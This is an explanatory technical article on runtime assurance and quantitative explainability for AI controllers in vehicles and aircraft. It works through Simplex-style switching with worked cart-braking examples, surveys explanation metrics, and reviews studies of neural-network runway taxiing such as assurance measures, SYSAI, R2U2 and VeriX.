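# Quantitative explainability and runtime assurance for AI-based autonomous systems

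## AI controllers, runtime checks and scores for explanations

Learned software now steers vehicles, aircraft and robots, but people cannot interpret its decisions. Quantitative explainability and runtime assurance are two responses to this problem. Quantitative explainability scores how well someone could understand the decisions. Runtime assurance uses a trusted monitor to check the learned software while the machine runs, and switches to a simpler controller when safety is at risk, without explaining the decisions.

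An AI controller is a learned component, usually a neural network, whose output controls a physical or technical system. It may do this directly, for example by computing a steering angle from a camera image. Or it may supply an estimate, such as the distance to the car ahead, which conventional software turns into a command. Both kinds count because a wrong estimate can cause a crash just as a wrong command can.

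Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, show that the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward, maps almost term for term onto that of control engineering. For example, a policy in reinforcement learning corresponds to a control law in engineering, a rule that turns sensor readings into commands. An engineer derives a control law from equations of motion and can usually say why each term is there. Training instead adjusts a very large set of numbers until the reward stops improving, so nobody chooses the individual values. Hobbs and Li note that anyone with access can look up these numbers, but they interact in such complicated ways that the network is still effectively a black box to a human user.

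### Why testing runs out

Repeated testing is an impractical way to establish that a black-box controller is safe enough for commercial aviation, because the permitted failure rate is so low. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) cite the standard for commercial aircraft, which requires that a failure that breaks the strictest safety constraints be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion per flight hour. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 114 years to log a billion hours. Even a billion hours without a failure would not prove that the controller met the standard, since one that failed three times as often as allowed would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of achieving the same record. Engineers would also have to restart the count whenever they retrained the network.

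Engineers don't test conventional software for a billion flight hours either. They make up the shortfall by inspecting the design, but inspection mostly fails for neural networks. Ordinary testing also relies on the assumption that a system that handles one case will handle a nearly identical one, and this assumption doesn't hold for neural networks. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Su and colleagues that changing a single pixel, too slight a change for a person to notice, can drastically alter a network's output. The paper also describes "long-tail" faults, which are errors on inputs so rare that extensive validation can miss them. Distribution shift adds to the risk of error. It is any difference between the data a model met in training or testing and the data it meets in use, such as the first snowfall for a car that learned to drive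 in California.

One alternative to testing is to try to prove mathematically that a network behaves properly on every input in some range. Tools for this exist, but Bansal and colleagues judge that they require too much computation to scale to the large networks in modern self-driving software. They instead let the network make mistakes and catch them during operation.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

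Runtime assurance separates keeping a machine safe from making it useful, on the idea that safety is the simpler job. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system with four parts. The primary controller, which can be an AI or a human pilot, computes the command that best serves the mission. A backup controller, simple enough to verify, computes a safe command regardless of the mission. A monitor tracks the machine's state, meaning its position, speed and anything else that determines how it will move. A switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the motors.

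A monitor alone would not be enough. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that the monitors common in pure software can detect a fault but cannot intervene. In a physical machine, a monitor may also detect the fault too late, when momentum has already made the outcome unavoidable.

The monitor therefore has to check whether the system is still in a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe. The set of all such states is the safety envelope. Checking for collisions is not enough, as Hobbs and colleagues illustrate with a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so at that instant it violates no safety constraint, but it can no longer avoid the crash. Hobbs and colleagues call the safety envelope the "safe set", and Abate and colleagues call it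 the "high assurance region". Other engineers use "safety envelope" differently, to mean the region in which a vehicle has permission to operate.

With the envelope in hand, the switching rule is short. At each check the monitor takes the current state *x* and the AI controller's command, and uses a model of the machine, *F*, to predict the state at the next check. If *S* is the safety envelope, then:

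command sent = AI command, if *F*(*x*, AI command) lies in *S*

command sent = backup command, otherwise

If the machine starts inside the envelope, it stays inside for as long as it runs. The monitor lets an AI command through only if the next state will be inside the envelope. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, and it keeps the machine inside from any state in the envelope. Either way, the machine is inside at the next check, and the same reasoning applies to every check after that.

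This argument does not depend on how the AI controller works or how well it performs, so engineers can retrain the controller without repeating the proof, and the proof gets no harder as the network grows. It does depend on its other premises. Bansal and colleagues list three before stating a safety theorem for their own design: the checking procedure never passes an unsafe action, the machine starts in a state from which a safe action exists and leads to another such state, and the safety software is operating within its stated limits. A safety guarantee is a statement proved to hold whenever its listed assumptions hold, which makes it different in kind from a measured success rate, however high. Hobbs and colleagues warn that real machines deviate from their models and that a significant deviation voids the guarantee. They also say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some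 confidence in the primary controller.

Finding the envelope is usually the hard part. Engineers can compute and store it in advance for simple machines, but for complicated ones the computation becomes intractable or yields an envelope much smaller than the true one. The alternative is to use a model to simulate the backup controller at every check and see whether it reaches a known safe condition, such as standing still or circling at a safe height. This scales better, but the longer the simulated escape, the more a small error in the starting state or the model can distort the result.

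### A cart and an obstacle

Suppose an AI controller drives a cart towards an obstacle. A mechanical governor caps the cart's speed at 10 m/s. The backup controller only applies the brakes, which slow the cart by 5 m/s every second. The monitor checks the distance to the obstacle every 0.2 seconds.

From speed *v*, with deceleration *a*, a vehicle needs *v*²/2*a* to stop. For the cart at full speed that is 100/10, or 10 m. But the monitor is blind between checks, and in 0.2 seconds the cart covers another 2 m. With *T* for the time between checks, the switching distance is

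*d* = *v*²/2*a* + *vT* = 10 + 2 = 12 m

The extra 2 m are easy to forget. Suppose the monitor switched at 10 m instead, and the cart was at 10.1 m during a check. The AI controller would keep control until the next check, at 8.1 m, and the cart would hit the obstacle at about 4.4 m/s despite full braking. Under the 12 m rule, the worst case is a check just above 12 m. The next check then comes just above 10 m, and the cart stops just short of the obstacle.

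Each number in the calculation is an assumption. If a wet floor cuts the braking to 4 m/s², the cart needs 12.5 m to stop, and a switch at exactly 12 m ends in a collision at 2 m/s. A sensor that overestimates the distance by half a metre or a brake that engages late has a similar effect. Engineers therefore add a buffer, sized by their judgement of how wrong the model might be.

The rule can also brake the cart far too early. At 2 m/s the cart can stop in 0.4 m, yet the rule brakes it at 12 m. For the same problem, a car approaching a wall, Hobbs and colleagues calculate the highest safe speed at each distance. For the cart, this is the square root of 2*ad*: 10 m/s at 10 m and 5 m/s at 2.5 m. A monitor that used this curve would interfere far less, but it would also need a reliable speed measurement and an allowance for any speed the AI controller might add before the next check.

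### From factory upgrades to fighter aircraft

The arrangement goes back to the Simplex architecture, which was designed for industrial and defence software rather than neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed it at Carnegie Mellon University because factories and defence systems kept running outdated software that was too risky to replace. The usual protection against failure was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This does not protect against a design error, which every copy shares, and it leads to what they call the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the others outvote them, but if the majority are upgraded, a bug in the new version brings the system down.

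Sha and colleagues solved this by letting the redundant parts differ. An oxygen mask is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin, but either will keep a passenger alive, which is the requirement that matters for safety. In the same way, a simple, reliable controller can back up an ambitious new one. Sha and colleagues sort the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states (those that bring damage or injury) and hazardous states, which are everything in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. To demonstrate the idea, they had a computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, even by adding bugs. They report that the audience could improve the balancing but could not make it worse.

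Sha restated the idea in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation chaired by Sha, describes it as a general method for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The method works regardless of what causes faults in the algorithm that provides the features, so it applies to neural networks as well as buggy code with little change. Sha also helped develop *Synergistic Simplex*, which applies the method to self-driving cars.

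The best-known working example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, contains no machine learning. It has been in American F-16 fighters since 2014 and treats the human pilot as the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues recount a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and Li report that the system had saved 13 pilots by 2023.

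This is strong evidence that the architecture can work, though the setting is favourable because mountains do not move and the aircraft carries a map of them. On a road, the monitor has to detect obstacles using sensors and software that engineers can verify. The self-driving design that Bansal and colleagues build on uses a laser scanner and a classical algorithm that is certain to detect an obstacle only if it is tall enough, and the required height grows with distance. This limit caps the speed at which the car is provably safe. For the cart above, the monitor would likewise have to reliably detect anything the cart should stop for from at least 12 m away.

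A monitor can also intervene too readily, which makes the machine useness and leads people to stop tolerating it. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. They had test pilots dive at the ground and pull up as late as they dared, and used the results to decide that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

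Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, express this trade-off as a formula. Their aircraft is a six-rotor drone whose backup controller cuts the thrust and opens a parachute, which cannot be undone in flight. The switch receives a penalty of 1 if the drone leaves its permitted region and a penalty of α if it opens the parachute, so a larger α makes it less likely to open the parachute. They trained the switch on simulated flights, and it consistently did better than one that engineers had designed by hand, although this is a measured success rate and does not guarantee safety.

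Some filters intervene more gently, adjusting the command only as much as safety requires instead of replacing it. With such a filter, the cart would begin to slow early and smoothly. A related method, called a shield, blocks actions whose risk, as estimated by a model of the environment, exceeds a set threshold.

### Three routes to an explanation

In the drone study, Lazarus and colleagues chose not to use a deep neural network for the switch because it would have been a second black box guarding the first. They restricted the switch to a weighted sum of a few quantities, including the drone's velocity, the wind, and the direction and distance of the nearest boundary. An engineer can read such a rule and see, for instance, that flying fast towards the boundary counts in favour of deploying the parachute. They concede that a weighted sum can express less than a deep network and depends heavily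 on someone picking the right quantities.

The most straightforward way to explain a controller is to make it simple enough to read directly, such as a weighted sum or a short decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. The controller is then its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent it.

When only a large network performs well enough, researchers explain its behavior without examining its internals. One way is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network and is often a decision tree. The designer runs the network on many states, records its actions, and trains the tree to reproduce them. People then read the tree as a description of the network, which is valid to the extent that the two agree.

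An attribution is more local. It takes one decision and gives each input a share in the output. For images, software usually draws the shares as a heatmap, with bright patches where the pixels mattered most. A toy controller shows the idea. Let closeness to the obstacle, speed and rain each run from 0 to 1, and let

brake = 0.7 × closeness + 0.2 × speed + 0.1 × rain

When all three inputs are 1, the brake is fully on at 1.0, and the inputs' shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The split is rarely this clear. If the rule were brake = closeness × speed and both inputs were 1, the output would again be 1, but removing either input would reduce it to 0, so each seems to account for the whole output. Attribution methods differ in how they divide the credit in such cases, which are common in neural networks.

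### What gets scored

An explanation score is a number that rates an explanation or how explainable a controller is. There is no agreed score. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, trace part of the disagreement to philosophy. Under one theory, an explanation describes causes and effects, while under another it corrects a mistake in someone's understanding of how a thing works. A score suited to the first kind of explanation may not suit the second, which depends on the listener. The common technical measures mostly compare the explanation with the model and don't account for the listener.

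Fidelity is the most important of these. It is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. For attributions the usual check is the deletion test: remove the input that the explanation ranks highest and see how far the output falls. Writing *f* for the controller and *x* for its inputs, the score after removing the top *k* inputs is

*D*ₖ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its *k* top-ranked inputs)

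In this example, removing an input from the toy controller means setting it to 0. If an explanation correctly ranks closeness first, removing the top-ranked input cuts the output from 1.0 to 0.3. If it wrongly ranks rain first, the output falls only to 0.9. The test reveals the wrong explanation without anyone inspecting the weights, so it can also be used on a network. Researchers often remove every input in turn and average the output along the way, with a low average indicating a good ranking. In the correct order, the toy controller's output runs 1.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0, and the average, measured as the area under that curve with its width set to 1, is 0.3. In the reverse order, the output runs 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0, and the area is 0.7. Researchers still have to decide what removal means. Zero is natural for rain, but a patch of a camera image could be made black, grey or blurred, and these choices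 can give different scores.

For surrogates, fidelity is a matter of agreement:

*A* = (test states where surrogate and controller choose the same action) / (all test states)

Suppose the toy controller counts as braking hard whenever its output exceeds 0.5, and the surrogate is the single rule "brake hard when closeness exceeds 0.5". If every combination of inputs is equally likely, the two agree about 92% of the time. They disagree only at middling distances, where speed and rain can change the decision. At closeness 0.45, for example, with speed and rain at 1, the controller brakes hard and the surrogate does not. The agreement rate also depends on which states are tested. On a long stretch of open road, where closeness is nearly always near 0, the two would agree almost perfectly.

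Stability asks whether small changes in the input leave the explanation roughly as it was. If *e*(*x*) is the list of shares that the explanation assigns at input *x*, a common form is

*L* = the largest value of ‖*e*(*x*′) − *e*(*x*)‖ / ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ over inputs *x*′ close to *x*

where the double bars measure the size of a change. Lower is steadier. For the toy controller, with each share equal to weight times input, the worst case is a change in closeness alone, and *L* is 0.7. Had the explanation reported only the weights, which never change, *L* would be 0, with the controller exactly as before. Nor is perfect steadiness always desirable. If a controller really does switch from following the lane to avoiding a pedestrian, its explanation ought to jump.

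Size applies to readable models and is the simplest of the measures:

*N* = the number of non-zero weights in a weighted sum, or the number of leaves (end points) in a decision tree

The toy controller has size 3. A tree with *N* leaves contains *N* − 1 yes-or-no questions, so a full tree ten questions deep has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 questions. A reader can follow any one decision through its ten questions but is unlikely to keep the whole tree in mind.

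Some designers also score how complete a system's decision record is, measured as the share of decisions for which the log holds everything a later investigator would need.

These measures partly overlap with official ones. According to Sovrano and colleagues, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization lists continuity, consistency and selectivity as the key measures of an explanation's quality. Continuity, as researchers generally use the word, is close to stability, and selectivity is close to the deletion test.

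### The question

Imagine that training had gone wrong and produced a different toy controller, with the weights for closeness and rain exchanged:

brake = 0.1 × closeness + 0.2 × speed + 0.7 × rain

An explanation that ranks rain first is now correct. In the deletion test, removing rain cuts the output from 1.0 to 0.3, the same drop that the correct explanation gave for the sensible controller. Stability is still 0.7 and size is still 3, so every score is unchanged. But on a dry day, at full speed and with an obstacle directly ahead, this controller applies less than a third of its maximum braking force.

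The scores accurately describe an explanation or a model. Sovrano and colleagues separate explainability from truth, since a good explanation may still be false. Safety, however, belongs to a larger system. Hobbs and Li define it as freedom from harm during operations, and class it among the properties that a component gains only as part of such a system, which for the cart includes the floor, the brakes and anyone in the way. A monitor that switches at 12 m deals with that system directly, within its assumptions, and would stop the badly trained cart without explaining why it failed to brake. An explanation would show an engineer what to repair, provided that somebody reads it and sees that rain should not matter so much. A high score for an explanation is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the machine is safe.

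## An aircraft kept on the runway centreline by a neural network

Taxiing, the slow roll along the ground before take-off and after landing, has become a standard test case for learned components in aviation. A camera on the wing photographs the runway ahead, and a neural network estimates two errors from each image. The cross-track error, or offset, is the distance in metres between the nose wheel and the centreline. The heading error is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's direction. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer, so the network is an AI controller of the kind that only supplies estimates.

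TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system, has 24 layers, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). Other groups have used larger or smaller networks with different images, so the figures below can't be combined to assess any one system.

If positive values mean "to the right", the simplest controller is

steering = −(*k*₁ × estimated offset + *k*₂ × estimated heading error)

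where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are fixed positive numbers and a negative result turns the aircraft left. Some errors in the estimates barely matter to such a controller. If the offset comes out too high in one frame and too low in the next, the corrections largely cancel. A constant error does not cancel. If the network always places the aircraft 1 m too far to the right, the controller steers left until the estimate reaches zero, and the aircraft then rolls along 1 m to the left of the centreline while every reading looks perfect.

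This complicates runtime assurance because the switching rule in the previous section treats the machine's state as known. Here the network estimates that state, so a monitor that relied on the same estimate would miss the same 1 m error.

### A probability for the aircraft's position

One response is to calculate how likely the aircraft is to be close enough to the centreline, allowing for errors in the network's estimate. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, did this for an unmanned aircraft from an industrial partner, whose network had about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers. They call the result an assurance measure:

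Pr(|true offset| < 2 m)

The partner drew up the performance limits with professional pilots. Asaadi and colleagues treat a breach of the 2 m limit as a failure of reliability and use "safety" only to mean staying on the pavement. The two are related because an aircraft near the centreline is less likely to run off the side.

The probability comes from a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities that influence one another, with probabilities attached to each influence, repeated for every step in time. It is not a neural network. Asaadi and colleagues divided the width of the runway into nine bands, seven of them within 2 m of the centreline. At each step, the model calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each band. It starts from the previous step's probabilities and the offset and heading that the neural network estimated then, because the controller steered by those estimates.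 It also uses the current image, through 280 decision trees trained to sort runway images by true offset. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven inner bands. If the nine bands, from left to right, had probabilities of 1, 2, 5, 12, 35, 25, 12, 5 and 3%, the measure would be 96%.

The trees provide a second reading of the image. They were also trained on simulated runway pictures, so the check on one learned component depends partly on another. Asaadi and colleagues argue that their model is simple enough to inspect and formally verify, but they left the reliability of its software to future work.

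The model also receives a yes-or-no signal from a shift detector, which indicates whether the current image is an outlier because of a camera fault or distribution shift. The same researchers had previously found that the neural network was susceptible to such images. When the detector flags an image, the model no longer treats it as a good guide to the aircraft's position, and the model's uncertainty grows.

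The model can also forecast beyond the latest camera image. Asaadi and colleagues forecast six steps of 0.33 seconds, about two seconds in total. They based this horizon on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit. The forecast becomes less certain at each step because there are no new images to correct it. In one test scenario, the model gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was currently within the 2 m limit.

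Asaadi and colleagues declared the claim of assured taxiing false when the model gave at least a 30% probability that the aircraft was more than 2 m from the centreline. They chose 30% with the partner's engineers, as a compromise between running off the runway and stopping too often. The system then issued a command to continue, slow down or stop, based on the thresholds and a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to run off the side from its current state. The researchers left a more principled way of choosing among the commands for later.

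Stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a violation times the harm it would do exceeds the chance of a false alarm times the harm of an unnecessary stop. A 30% threshold therefore implies that a missed violation is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. That ratio would be far too low if a violation meant leaving the pavement, but it is easier to defend if there is still pavement to spare beyond the limit.

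Asaadi and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model falls back on a uniform distribution when its inputs are unlike its training data. If uniform means equal weight on each of the nine bands, the two outer bands together get 2/9, or about 22%, which is below the 30% threshold. The aircraft would therefore be allowed to continue even when the model had no information about its position. The decision would then depend as much on the width of the bands as on the evidence, and an engineer would want a separate rule for when the probabilities are uniform.

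### How well the probability worked

Asaadi and colleagues built the model from about 37,000 images and tested it in a commercial flight simulator, at constant taxiing speed and under different combinations of weather and time of day. For comparison, they used a crude alarm that went off whenever the neural network's estimated offset reached 2 m. Sensitivity here is the share of in-limit cases that a method correctly accepts, and specificity is the share of real violations that it catches.

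| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Network alone: sensitivity | Network alone: specificity | Probability model: sensitivity | Probability model: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
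| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 100% | 20% | 98% | 80% |

In the fourth row, under a sky that was not in the training data, the network's own estimate revealed 1% of the violations, while the probability model caught 99%. However, the model also rejected a fifth of the cases in which the aircraft was within its limits, and a crew would soon tire of that. Unfamiliar weather can't fully explain the network's failures, because it also missed four in five violations on a clear late morning, after training on clear mornings. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that its estimates are biased under those conditions, and a controller cannot remove a bias by averaging.

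They call themselves "cautiously optimistic" and concede that the validation was not exhaustive. Their caution seems right, because the perfect scores come from three simulated settings and the model learned from the same simulator that supplied the tests. The scores are therefore weak evidence of performance on a real runway with rubber marks and puddles.

### Monitoring a property and measuring confidence in it

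A conventional monitor compares a value with a limit. Given an estimated offset of 1.1 m, it reports that the aircraft is within 2 m. An assurance measure might combine the same estimate with an outlier warning and the aircraft's recent motion, and give a probability of only 65% that the aircraft is within 2 m. Asaadi and colleagues say that a monitor evaluates a property of the system, while their measure expresses confidence in what is known about that property. The measure also covers future states, whereas monitors usually assess the present. Monitors are still needed, because the shift detector that provides input to the measure is itself a monitor.

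Asaadi and colleagues want such numbers for assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended on a particular mission and in a particular environment. Engineers usually write an assurance case before the system enters service, and it can go out of date when the system or its surroundings change. A dynamic assurance case adds measurements that are updated during operation. Asaadi and colleagues would revise the written argument only between missions, because people read it, but update the numbers during a mission so that software can respond.

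Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, applied the same idea to a fleet of NASA mapping rovers. Their argument that a rover estimates its position accurately depends on two checks. The engineers initially expected each check to catch 99% of large position errors. Monitors on the rover send data to ground control, which tracks measures such as how often position errors have occurred and whether they are getting worse. If the data no longer support the 99% figure, the operators can see which part of the argument has weakened.

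Confidence can also be directed at the premises of a proof. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and has passed formal verification under several assumptions, for example that its distance readings are accurate to within a fixed error. If the proof is sound, the vehicle is safe whenever the relevant assumptions hold, so

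Pr(safe) ≥ Pr(all relevant assumptions hold)

Which assumptions are relevant depends on the situation. Once the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the assumption that it never overlooks one no longer matters, but its estimate of the distance to the obstacle must be accurate. In the example, five assumptions matter when the vehicle has detected an obstacle and four when it has not.

(The numbers can fall quickly. With 95% confidence in each of five assumptions, the worst case is only 75% confidence in all five. Multiplying the five figures would give 77%, but this requires them to be independent, and one blurred sonar image can break several at once.)

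This position paper's monitors were still under development, but it shows how a system could check at runtime whether a guarantee still applies, which a proof alone cannot do. But an assumption can fail without the vehicle being about to crash, so the lower bound may be much too pessimistic.

### Mapping where the system fails

Another approach is to find out in advance which conditions make taxiing go wrong and keep the aircraft out of them. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, did this with SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI). SYSAI can treat the neural network, the controller and the simulated aircraft as a single black box. It sets the starting conditions, runs the simulator and records the outcome, such as the aircraft's largest offset from the centreline.

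In the extended study by He and Schumann (2024), *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, each simulated run took about three minutes. Trying every combination of ten values for each of five conditions would take 100,000 runs, or about 208 days. SYSAI therefore builds a statistical model from a few runs and uses it to choose the next. The model is a collection of regression trees, each of which divides the space of conditions into regions and fits a simple formula to each region. Variation among the trees indicates how uncertain a prediction is. SYSAI concentrates new runs near the boundary between success and failure, where they are most informative, and then describes the boundary by a simple shape such as an ellipse.

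He and Schumann call the area inside the boundary a safety envelope. It contains the starting conditions from which the learned system stays within a chosen offset and, unlike the envelope in the previous section, its definition does not include a backup controller. The boundary is also a statistical estimate from a finite number of runs, so a failure could lie inside it.

In the 2022 experiments, SYSAI varied the aircraft's initial offset and heading. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet on the offset, about half succeeded with 40 feet, and all succeeded with 50 feet. Forty feet is about 12 m, six times the limit that Asaadi and colleagues used, so a run counted as successful in the 2022 experiments could be a serious violation in their study. Starts to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than starts to the right. The cause is not clear from the map, and He and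 colleagues suggest investigating the training data, camera placement and controller design.

With the 40-foot limit, the system performed satisfactorily only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Earlier images were too dark for a network trained on pictures from 9 am, and by 3 pm the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that was absent from the training images. He and Schumann write that the tracking then "effectively stops working".

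The tests also used a black square on the image to imitate dirt on the lens. The square did no harm in most places, but it could make the aircraft fail when it was near the horizon or in an area close to the front wheel. A monitor that shut the network down whenever it detected any dirt would therefore raise many false alarms, and one that ignored dirt would miss the dangerous spots. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt.

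The results become rules for R2U2 (the Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit), a monitor that runs on board and checks how signals behave over time, typically once or ten times a second. The rules come in several kinds:

- *Position:* if the aircraft is near the right edge, it must not point further right for more than 10 seconds.
- *Network output:* the estimates must not jump around, and they must not stay frozen for long either.
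- *Environment:* the system may operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm.
- *Dirt:* if the first network is active and an obstruction appears in a region that SYSAI has marked as risky, the second network takes over.

Tolerating short lapses prevents false alarms, but it can also allow lapses long enough to matter. One rule in the 2022 study raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for more than 10 seconds. At 5 m/s, the upper speed limit in another rule, an aircraft with a constant heading error of 10 degrees would drift about 8.7 m sideways in that time. The time-of-day rule also looks lenient, since He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 pm.

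When a rule fails, the monitor switches to another network if one suits the conditions. If none does, a conventional fallback takes over, as in the Simplex architecture and the industry standard ASTM F3269. The fallback can be dead reckoning, which works out the position from speed and direction, or it can stop the aircraft and call a remote operator. Further rules limit how often the system may switch back and forth.

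The first network is slightly biased when the aircraft is left of the centreline, and the second makes substantial errors when the aircraft is far to the right, so the rules select a network according to the offset. This is a weakness because the offset is itself estimated by the networks. An estimate on the wrong side of the line could lead the rules to select the wrong network, whose estimate might then agree with the mistaken one. He and Schumann add a navigation signal such as GPS to improve the monitor, though they do not treat the signal's measurements as verified.

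The paper describes the monitor as giving an assured verdict that the selected network performs safely, even though the network is untrusted. The verdict can be no more reliable than SYSAI's map, which comes from the X-Plane flight simulator. The experiments measure the networks and the steering loop but don't compare runs with and without switching, so the number of failures switching would prevent is unknown.

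### Proving which pixels are enough

The dirt experiment shows where an obstruction disrupts taxiing, but not which parts of a given image keep the estimate stable. The VeriX method (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) finds a set of pixels and proves that, as long as they keep their values, the others can vary within a bound without changing the network's output by more than a set tolerance.

Write *f* for the network, *x* for the image, ε for the bound on each pixel and δ for the tolerance on the output. A set of pixels *A* is a robust explanation if, for every altered image *x*′,

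if *x*′ equals *x* on *A* and differs by at most ε at every other pixel, then |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ

The explanation is optimal if every pixel in *A* is needed. This means that if any one of them could also vary by up to ε, some combination of changes would push the output beyond δ. VeriX builds such a set as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by how much the output changes when each is deleted or reversed, starting with the least influential.
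2. Take the next pixel and let it vary, along with all the pixels already found to be irrelevant. Hold the rest fixed.
3. Have a verification program check whether any permitted change can move the output by more than δ.
4. If it proves that none can, mark the pixel as irrelevant. Otherwise add it to the explanation, and keep any altered image that the program found as an example of how the output could change.
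5. Repeat until every pixel has been sorted.

Suppose an image had only three pixels, with brightness *p*, *q* and *r* between 0 and 1, and the estimated offset in metres was 16*p* + 10*q* + 10*r*. Let each pixel vary by 0.05 and set the tolerance to 1.1 m. Individually, the pixels can shift the estimate by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 m. VeriX starts with *q* and *r*, which together can shift it by 1 m, so both are irrelevant. Adding *p* would bring the total to 1.8 m, so the explanation is *p* alone. If the search had started with *p*, then *p* would have been irrelevant and adding either *q* or *r* would have exceeded the tolerance, so the explanation would have been *q* and *r*. Both explanations are correct and optimal, although they share no pixels.

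A decision can therefore have more than one proved explanation, and the one found may not be the smallest. Wu and colleagues don't search for the smallest because that would take too much computation, but their ranking reduced the average explanation from 294 pixels to 181 on images of handwritten digits. Following a reviewer, they suggest that size could be a rough guide to which explanation of a decision deserves more trust.

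The proof makes a practical difference. Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a popular method that picks out image segments which almost always preserve the output. They superimposed other images on the parts that Anchors had left out. After 1,000 such changes per image, only 37 of 100 explanations for digits still held, and only 15 of 100 for traffic signs. VeriX's explanations cannot fail within their bound if the verification program is sound. The comparison was uneven, however, because the test of Anchors allowed much larger changes than the 5% and 0.5% bounds in the corresponding VeriX runs.

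For taxiing, Wu and colleagues shrank each camera view to a grey image of 27 by 54 pixels and trained a network to estimate the offset. Its average error on test images was 0.824 m. With a bound of 5%, the explanations consisted mostly of the centreline and the more distant line at the side of the taxiway. They also included dark pixels at the bottom centre, which makes sense because the absence of a line there also indicates the aircraft's position. The six examples in the paper make the network look more accurate than it is, since their errors average about 0.1 m, an eighth of the test-set average.

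The definition doesn't support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that a modest change in brightness, for instance because of the weather, would keep the estimate acceptable and not compromise taxiing. It holds the explanation's pixels fixed, whereas a passing cloud darkens the centreline along with everything else. To cover that case, the verification program would have to let every pixel vary, and if the estimate then stayed within tolerance, the explanation would contain no pixels.

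VeriX, at least in this form, is too slow to use during taxiing. With a 3% bound, an explanation took about 115 seconds for the smallest taxiing network and 8,815 seconds (nearly two and a half hours) for a convolutional one. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s covers 575 m in 115 seconds. A faster, less thorough verification program can reduce the time. When it fails to reach a conclusion about a pixel, VeriX keeps that pixel in the explanation, so the explanation gets larger but remains valid. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents a successor, VeriX+, that produces smaller explanations in less time.

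### One shadow, three kinds of number

The afternoon shadow in the NASA simulations is useful for comparing the approaches. SYSAI's success rate for 3 pm describes a group of runs under similar conditions. It gives an engineer grounds to ban taxiing at that hour, even on afternoons when the aircraft would have taxied successfully.

An assurance measure would give the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline at that moment. If the shift detector flagged the shadow as unfamiliar, the model would give the image less weight, and that probability would likely fall. If the detector missed the shadow, the measure could stay high because the model was wrongly relying on the image.

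VeriX would describe the network's response to a single image. Suppose the network mistook the edge of the shadow for the centreline and placed the aircraft 3 m from its true position. VeriX could still prove that certain pixels were enough to hold that estimate steady, because it explains the network's output whether or not it is correct. An engineer who saw the edge of the shadow among those pixels would learn what to fix, but the proof would not make the aircraft stop.

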